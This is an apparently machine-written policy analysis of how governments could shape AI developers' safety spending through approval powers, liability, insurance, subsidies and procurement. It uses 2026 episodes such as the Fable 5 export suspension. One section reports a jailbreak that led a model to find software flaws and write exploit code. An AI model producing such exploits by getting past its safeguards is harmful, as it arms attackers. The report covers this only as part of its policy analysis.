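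There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power. The power covers only the European market, so the developer could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the $100 million a day in the example, ending a European block ten days sooner is worth at most $200 million.

Since its interim rules took effect in August 2023, China has required many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment before companies offer them to the public. These assessments focus largely on the content a service produces, including political content, so they may do little to support work on preventing catastrophes.

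The United States has no general requirement for approval. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models, but did not require them to get permission before release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Later that month, his administration used a different law to much greater effect.

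### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States, as News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

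Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland report that the department imposed the rule in a private letter, and that lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to an AI model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode ended without a court ruling on the question.

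Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, and the models went offline within hours, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). An earlier account, The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, traced the order to a jailbreak posted on X. The Amazon version is better supported because Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed Amazon's findings.

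Amazon affected Anthropic far more through its report than it could have as a shareholder without votes. Amazon may not have wanted a shutdown, since it also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

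The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. In a letter seen by Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

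Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers.

### Did the suspension raise safety spending?

The suspension probably raised Anthropic's safety spending, but the company gave no sums, so outsiders can't tell by how much. Besides building the classifier, Anthropic promised a team to watch for reports of new jailbreaks around the clock, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for the government's testing and research.

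Some of this spending might have happened anyway. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff. It also acknowledged that its promises to the government partly reflected existing cooperation. Anthropic's July estimate of its safety compute came after the suspension, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

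If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous, its engineers spent part of June on extra work to fix a minor problem. If any of them left work on a more serious problem to help, that would have made the models less safe, even if the safety budget rose.

The order also affected OpenAI. At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

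### Proposals for a permanent system

OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project have each proposed a more orderly system. They disagree about how much an outsider should be able to stop:

| Proposal | Training and internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No power to block | Compulsory tests, but no power to block |
| Amodei, June 2026 | No power to block | Government can block |
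| Amodei, November 2026 | Government can block | Government can block |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Developer must keep its total risk below a limit | Covered by the same limit |

Under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, CAISI would test every frontier model before its release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. These terms give the developer little reason to pay for a better test result. It might even gain by handing over documents slowly, so that the deadline passes before the testers find anything embarrassing. Congress could prevent that by starting the testing period only when CAISI has everything it needs.

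In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block a model's release if outside tests found unacceptable risks. The power would apply only to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

By 30 November Amodei wanted the plan to cover training and internal use too. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that summarizes the plan in detail, says an agency such as CAISI would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability. The agency could block a model that didn't meet them, even if the model posed no immediate danger.

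When the agency publishes its requirements, developers know in advance what they will have to pay for. If it requires protection against theft by foreign governments for any model above a certain level, a developer that plans to train such a model next summer has a strong reason to start improving its security now. It also matters that the agency's power covers internal use, because power over releases alone would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack.

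Amodei would add a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, and the AI Futures Project has suggested about nine months. Doing safety work can't shorten the wait, but Amodei would probably exempt some safety work from it. Safety researchers could then use the company's best model two or three months before capability researchers could. That might draw more effort into safety, or persuade capability researchers to relabel their projects as safety work.

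Congress has made little progress on AI legislation. Stanton expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Some Democrats want to go further than Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

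### A limit on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project would eventually have the government directly limit each developer's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The average would have to stay below a maximum, for example 1 percent a month.

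Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a developer's risk at 0.5, 0.8 and 2.9 percent. The average is 1.4 percent, so the developer is over the limit even though two of the three think it is under. The developer could reduce the average to 0.9 percent by spending $40 million a month on better monitoring, or by giving up internal use of its newest model at a cost of $300 million a month. It would choose the monitoring. The limit gives the developer a reason to find the cheapest way of reducing risk, without setting how much it must spend.

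The 1 percent limit is only an illustration. The group starts from an 18-month period and a 75 percent risk, as Gan's model does. It supposes that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent without losing the lead to China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 percent. If progress slowed and the period grew to three years, the total would be about 66 percent, so the monthly limit would have to be lower. For comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

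A monthly limit could also distort the safety budget, because it rewards work that reduces risk now, such as monitoring, more than alignment research that might take years to help. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates. Arguing with the most pessimistic assessor might cost a developer less than paying for monitoring.

### What embedded evaluators can see

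Outsiders can't judge these risks well without seeing what happens inside a company. Amodei therefore wants the law to require every frontier developer to give evaluators access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators could be government officials or staff of government-licensed private organisations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November.

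An employee can usually read internal messages, look up test results and ask colleagues what went wrong. An evaluator with the same access at OpenAI in 2023 could have learned that managers kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than this, partly to protect their trade secrets.

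Neither company appears to have let its evaluators stop a training run or a release. About two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator could have disagreed with the staff who saw no need to stop the test, but OpenAI would still have made the decision. If the evaluator had been able to alert an agency with the power to block internal use, the agency would have had about two weeks to act.

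### Would officials understand what they were blocking?

The Fable 5 order is a worrying example of officials acting on a problem they may not have understood. *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, by Myle, reports that officials wanted Anthropic to block every jailbreak and that security researchers consider this impossible. A regulator in that position has formal authority but must rely on the developer to tell it what can be fixed.

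Better tests would help, but many don't exist yet. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's ability to escape human control or build its own successors, and that even tests for cyber and biological dangers lack agreed methods. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and says this is partly why Anthropic supported only disclosure laws until this year.

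Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private firms. The government also has classified intelligence that private testers lack. A law could require the agency to give a developer its technical findings in writing, so that the developer knows what to fix. But decisions to block a project over the risk of losing control of an AI would still depend heavily on judgement.

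### Spending to pass the test

A developer that wants to end a block has reason to fix what the regulator tests and little else. Anthropic's new classifier targeted the technique in Amazon's report. It may do little against jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, and searching for such jailbreaks would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. thezvi also points out that the leading developers already test their models and hire outside testers, so making this compulsory could change little unless failing the tests has consequences.

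Companies might also hire whichever tester is most lenient. Anthropic's June proposal would counter this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The agency could also change its tests without notice, so preparing for last year's tests would not be enough.

Regulators also need to know which failures are serious enough to justify a block. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. It would score how much new capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. A regulator could use the scale to concentrate developers' spending on the worst failures, though it should check the scores itself because the companies have an interest in low scores.

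### Political misuse

A government could use safety as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department issued its order, which cited "undefined national security concerns", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. This is weak evidence of misuse, because OpenAI received a similar request soon afterwards and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. But the letter was private, so it was hard for outsiders to judge the government's motives.

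Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam's objection that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does propose some protection. He would limit those officials' power to listed dangers, require safeguards against favouritism and make the agency follow a defined procedure.

Those rules will help only if a company can enforce them quickly. If a block costs the company $100 million a day, 18 days cost $1.8 billion, and a court that takes six months to overturn the block acts too late. While it waits, the company might agree to almost anything, including demands unrelated to safety. For example, a government could demand fewer restrictions on military use before lifting the block. The AI Futures Project considers risk assessments especially open to this kind of abuse because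 they are subjective, whereas a limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company.

### Who can afford to wait?

Compliance costs would weigh most on new competitors, as they would under a spending floor. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) raises this objection. Large companies can also survive a longer block. Anthropic could still sell its older models while Fable 5 was offline. A startup with one model, $400 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a day would run out of money after being blocked for 80 days. A 60-day block would use up three quarters of its savings and might frighten off new investors.

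How much this matters depends on which companies the rule covers. Hot Air quotes a critic who says draft legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, about 1 percent of what today's frontier models use. If so, it could affect many companies well behind the leaders. California's threshold is ten times higher. Anthropic's June proposal would have the government review the thresholds at least yearly and eventually base them on what models can do.

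The government could also pay for the tests. Testing 15 models a year at $20 million each would cost $300 million, which is what the developer in the earlier example loses in three days. The government could test smaller companies' models first, since a delay would hurt them most.

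## Can liability, subsidies and government contracts steer safety spending?

A government that lacks the expertise to judge a developer's projects can still change the developer's financial incentives. It can make the developer pay for the harm its models cause, tax risky releases, subsidise research, or use its own purchases as leverage. Some of these measures can lead the developer to spend less on safety.

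### Paying for the damage

Liability means that people harmed by a product can make the company responsible pay them. Suppose a developer spends x on safety, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident, and an accident would cost it D in damages. Its expected cost is:

x + p(x) × D

One more dollar of safety work adds a dollar to the first term and lowers the second by D times the fall in p. The total is lowest where these two changes are equal in size, so the developer spends until the last dollar reduces its expected damages by a dollar. If D covers all the harm to everyone, that is also the right amount for the public.

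In the table, an accident does $10 billion of harm. One developer could pay all of it, and another would be bankrupt after paying $4 billion.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected damages, able to pay $10 billion | Expected damages, able to pay $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000 million | $400 million |
| $100 million | 6% | $600 million | $240 million |
| $200 million | 4% | $400 million | $160 million |
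| $300 million | 2.5% | $250 million | $100 million |
| $400 million | 2% | $200 million | $80 million |

The first developer spends $300 million, because the third $100 million saves it $150 million and a fourth would save only $50 million. The second stops at $100 million, because another $100 million would save it only $80 million. Liability has less effect when victims might lose in court, just as a fine has less effect when it might not be enforced. If the first developer's victims had only a 40 percent chance of winning, that developer would also stop at $100 million.

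Courts can partly fix this by making a developer pay only if it was careless. If they treat spending $300 million on safety as reasonable care, the poorer developer can spend that much and owe nothing. Spending only $100 million would cost it $340 million including expected damages, so it meets the standard. But courts then have to know how much care was reasonable, which outsiders usually don't know.

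After its share sale, Anthropic has roughly $249 billion in cash and investments, enough to pay for most accidents but not for a catastrophe that caused $10 trillion of damage. Even if its owners lost the whole company, worth $2 trillion, they would bear only a fifth of that damage.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If a fault causes 50 minor accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each minor accident would carry an extra $20 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. But nobody knows that ratio for any AI fault, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. For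 an accident that did $100 million of harm, $20 billion would be 200 times the loss.

Private claims can still be much larger than the fines in AI laws. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The copyright holders in that case could point to particular books, but it is much harder to prove that a particular model helped somebody carry out an attack.

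New EU product liability rules cover software, but the European Commission dropped a separate proposal for AI liability in 2025. Under the new rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

### What insurance adds

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive that bankruptcy removes. Suppose the poorer developer has to buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Raising safety spending from $100 million to $300 million cuts the premium from $600 million to $250 million, so the developer spends the $300 million. The developer would not buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of the cover pays for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers.

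This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. If the insurer charges $400 million regardless of how careful the developer is, a fully insured developer saves nothing by preventing accidents and may spend nothing on safety. An insurer with billions at stake would have reason to send in its own inspectors, and could charge more to a developer that refused them.

A new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims from companies' policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3 percent of the harm in the example. Insurers normally use past claims to set prices, and they fear that a single fault in a popular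 model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once.

### Why taxes fail when people disagree about risk

A government could also tax the harm and keep the money, so that no victim has to sue. Guerreiro and colleagues study such taxes in a model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its AI system to everybody or try it first on a limited group, and a trial on a larger group is more likely to reveal something. The developer can withdraw the system after the first period. It also expects less harm than the regulator does, and neither persuades the other.

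A tax equal to the actual harm, collected after the harm occurs, would work perfectly if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, but it can fail if they disagree. Suppose a release would earn the developer $6 billion, which is everything the model is worth to its users. The regulator expects $10 billion of harm to other people, and the developer expects $4 billion. The developer therefore expects a $2 billion profit after the tax and releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $4 billion.

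Charging the regulator's $10 billion estimate in advance would stop that release, but the developer would still run too large a trial. Suppose the regulator thinks a trial has a 20 percent chance of showing that the model is safe enough to sell, while the developer thinks the chance is 60 percent. If that result is worth $5 billion, the regulator values the trial's information at $1 billion and the developer values it at $3 billion. An extra $2 billion tax would correct the difference, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer can avoid the tax by claiming to be as pessimistic as the regulator.

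Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages, which doesn't require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether the model stays on sale.

The result depends on judging everything by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is wrong, the policy will be wrong too. It also requires that the product can be withdrawn, but a developer can't recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. The developer in the analysis chooses how widely to release its product, not how much to spend on making it safer, so the result is of little use for estimating the size of a safety budget.

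The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) instead found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm. The recommendation changed so much between drafts that it is a weak basis for choosing a policy.

### When cheaper chips make a race safer

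Governments and cloud companies can also change the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what that does to developers racing each other. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning a fixed prize, and a disaster hurts everybody. The two kinds of work produce:

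performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of no disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A and B are constants. When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

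For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster. A price cut then leads it to use four times as much compute for both purposes.

| θ | Chance of no disaster with four times the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |

In the last row, the developer does four times as much safety work but is more dangerous, because its system has become more capable. Someone who looked only at the safety budget would think the subsidy had worked. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

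The effect of giving one developer a discount on chips depends on how large the discount is. If it is large enough that rivals cannot compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about them and use its cheap chips for safety, and the chance of disaster can fall almost to zero. A smaller discount may intensify the race instead. The near-zero result also requires that the developer wants to win and gains nothing from performance itself, which is a poor description of a company that sells its models.

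Jensen and colleagues find that giving the discount to the most careful company reliably helps only if its rivals think safety is trivially easy, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. When the companies' attitudes to safety are closer, helping the careful one can lead its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that. These findings are patterns in computer solutions at many chosen values, not mathematical proofs.

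The model's discount also comes without conditions, so developers can use the chips for anything. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts offered in return for a promised level of safety. Such a discount would resemble an earmarked grant and have the same fungibility problem.

Han and others found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could go too far and suppress useful innovation.

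A tax could also fund a subsidy. According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A 1 percent tax on Anthropic's compute bill would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026. The tax would also make compute more expensive for everyone who paid it, which is safer in the race model if θ is high.

### Speed, safety and the number of competitors

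*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that each company divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. The first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks, wins a prize. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, while safety reduces the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every company no matter which one caused it.

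Splitting the same total resources among more companies makes each favour speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, doom would cost each company $300 billion, and the chance of doom is 30 percent. A company that wins the race expects to lose $20 billion (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300). A company that stays out while another wins expects to lose $90 billion, so racing still looks better.

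The effect of subsidies depends on how many companies are competing. When there are few competitors and AGI is still worth having, giving every company more resources can reduce the risk of doom, because they use some of the extra for safety. When there are too many, it increases the risk. Taxing chips in the first case or subsidising them in the second would therefore make matters worse. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Nobody has estimated which case applies to today's industry, and competition authorities would be unlikely to welcome a policy that removes rivals.

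The model also supports two gentler measures. A company that can credibly commit to moving slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and a cautious government AI project can have the same effect. Both work only if rivals believe the slower pace is real. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a safe pace. Outside evaluators who publish what each company's models can do might therefore support safety spending without a tax or subsidy.

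### Does public money add to private research?

Economists have much more evidence on ordinary research subsidies than on safety. The worry is that public money will replace a company's own research spending, a form of fungibility called crowding out. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 33 sets of results and found that public money replaced private money in 11 of them. It did so in 9 of the 19 studies of individual companies or their divisions, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

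Many of these studies relied on simple comparisons, which can make a useless subsidy look effective because governments prefer to fund companies with promising projects that would have spent more anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) later tried to avoid this problem by using changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics instead of companies' prospects. It found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research.

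Company size seems to matter. Lach (2002), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, found that each extra shekel of subsidy in Israel led small companies to spend about 11 more shekels of their own, while large companies showed no reliable increase. A small company may be unable to start a project without help, whereas a large one can usually pay for any project it wants. Frontier developers are far closer to the large companies in this respect.

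Higher spending can also mean higher pay for the same work. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that much of the extra US government research money went into salaries, and that ignoring this could make the policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it was. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a sudden subsidy would probably raise their pay in the same way until more people had trained.

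Developers could also relabel other spending as safety spending. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that about a quarter of the research these companies reported was relabelled spending of other kinds, though most of it was real. This is the closest evidence on how much relabelling a minimum safety share would cause. The estimate may be too low for AI, because safety research is harder to tell apart from capability research than research is from office costs.

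### Public grants for AI safety

Governments have mostly paid for safety research outside the frontier developers, and in small amounts. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries for the first grants. The fund offers researchers £50,000 to £1 million each, plus access to computing power. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million safety research programme in 2023, a quarter of it funded by Open Philanthropy.

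The British fund's £27 million (about $36 million) is about a tenth of the rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for the first half of 2026. The money goes mainly to universities and nonprofits, so it can support ideas that no developer would pay for, but it gives the government no say over a developer's budget.

Some of the money comes from the developers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the original partners. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether its contribution was additional or came out of its alignment team's budget.

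### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI can also bargain over how developers make it, and the United States has used that power against a developer's restrictions on military use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose.

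Talks failed in February 2026, and on 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label. Competitors meanwhile signed Pentagon deals with fewer restrictions.

The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage, because its full value was 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The greater threat was the loss of other customers. President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic is suing over its losses and so has reason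 to estimate them high, but even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

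Both courts accepted that the first of the two laws requires a bad motive, which Anthropic didn't have. The Washington majority held that the second law does not, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge thought the second law required a bad motive too.

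The evidence that persuaded the majority included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court also took seriously the risk that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. Training a model to refuse some requests and keeping the ability to stop it are ordinary safety measures. A developer that wants military work now has a reason to spend less on them, or at least to build a version without them.

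The ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

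Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the designation didn't stop it from raising $81 billion in November. The Pentagon therefore could not change the policy of a company with plenty of other customers. A smaller developer that relied on defence contractors would have found it much harder to refuse. The dispute was not about the size of Anthropic's safety budget, and the company has not said whether the lost business reduced it.

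The same buying power could raise safety spending. If the Pentagon required every AI supplier to protect its models against theft by foreign governments, paying for that protection wouldn't put any supplier at a disadvantage to the others. But the Pentagon faces the same limit as any funder. The $60 million of profit from a $200 million contract wouldn't cover $100 million of security that the company doesn't want.

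### Small shareholdings with special rights in China

The Chinese state can influence developers through shareholdings as well as regulation. In 2021 a company backed by state bodies, including the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. All three groups develop AI models. These holdings are called golden shares because they carry far more power than their size suggests, much like the single share that gives Anthropic's founders half the votes.

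A director appointed this way could question a safety budget or ask for a larger one. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the director at ByteDance's subsidiary had a say in business strategy and investment plans. But the stakes appear mainly intended to control online content, and no public evidence connects them to spending on preventing AI catastrophes. A state director might count censorship as safety, and a company could then report a growing safety budget that did nothing to keep its models under control.

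Chinese governments also offer developers money and chips. State funds have invested in the AI company Zhipu, and several cities give AI companies vouchers for cheap computing power. Vouchers that a company can use for any work are like the unconditional discount that Jensen and colleagues modelled, so they could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder more capable models are to control.

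## What happened when regulators controlled safety budgets in other industries?

California's utility commission, the US regulator of national banks and the Pentagon have each had more say over companies' budgets than any outsider now has over an AI developer's. The commission sets the prices that pay for gas pipeline safety. The bank regulator licenses Citibank. The Pentagon was the main customer of the defence companies whose research plans it reviewed. Even so, they often struggled to find out how companies spent the money.

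### Pipeline safety in California

Most homes in northern California that use gas can get it only through Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) pipes. Because customers can't switch, the California Public Utilities Commission decides what PG&E may charge. Every few years, PG&E forecasts its costs, including the cost of safety work, and the commission approves an amount that the company may collect from customers. This is called cost recovery.

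The commission uses the approved amount to set the price of gas, but it doesn't normally require the utility to spend that amount. If the commission approves $100 million a year for pipe maintenance and the utility spends $90 million, the utility can keep the $10 million difference each year until the commission next reviews its prices. That is a fair reward if the utility found a cheaper way to inspect pipes, and customers will pay less after the review. But the accounts would look the same if the utility had left leaking pipes in the ground and customers had paid for work it didn't do.

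On 9 September 2010, a large PG&E gas pipe exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The commission later had Overland Consulting examine PG&E's spending. Overland found that from 1999 to 2010 the company regularly spent less than it had collected to repair and maintain the small pipes that deliver gas to homes and businesses. The difference came to $50 million, or about $4 million a year, according to Insurance Journal (2013). Overland could not say exactly how PG&E had spent that money, and blamed ineffective senior management, Claims Journal (2013) reported.

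That $50 million could not have prevented the San Bruno explosion, because the pipe that blew up was a transmission line, one of the large pipes that carry gas over long distances. An earlier Overland audit found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining transmission lines, according to *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, a press report reprinted by the Consumer Federation of California.

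Other experts disagreed. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* compared 12 years of PG&E's spending on gas transmission and storage with the amounts included in its approved prices, and found that the company had spent at least as much as the commission allowed. Neither firm was neutral, since Overland was working for the regulator's side and Brattle's testimony helped the utility. PG&E also disputed some of the 2013 findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than it received from customers, which could be true even if it had underspent before the explosion.

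More money also might not have prevented the San Bruno explosion. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, traced the explosion to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records wrongly described the section as seamless, so a bigger inspection budget might have paid for more inspections of the wrong kind. The NTSB made 29 safety recommendations, two of which were for the commission.

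### Giving unspent money back

California has since made it harder for utilities to profit by skipping safety work. In 2014, the commission introduced annual reports in which utilities compare their approved and actual spending on safety, reliability and maintenance, and explain large differences. The reports can also show how much of the planned work was completed, such as miles of pipe replaced. A 2017 state law requires gas and electricity utilities to tell the commission when they redirect money approved for these purposes.

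For some programmes the commission goes further and uses a balancing account, which tracks the gap between what customers paid and what the utility spent. A one-way account returns unspent money to customers but gives the utility nothing extra if it overspends. A two-way account also lets it recover overspending, usually after a review. Here is how each would work if the commission had approved $100 million:

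| Utility spends | No account | One-way account | Two-way account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | Keeps $30 million | Returns $30 million | Returns $30 million |
| $100 million | Breaks even | Breaks even | Breaks even |
| $130 million | Loses $30 million | Loses $30 million | Can ask customers for $30 million |

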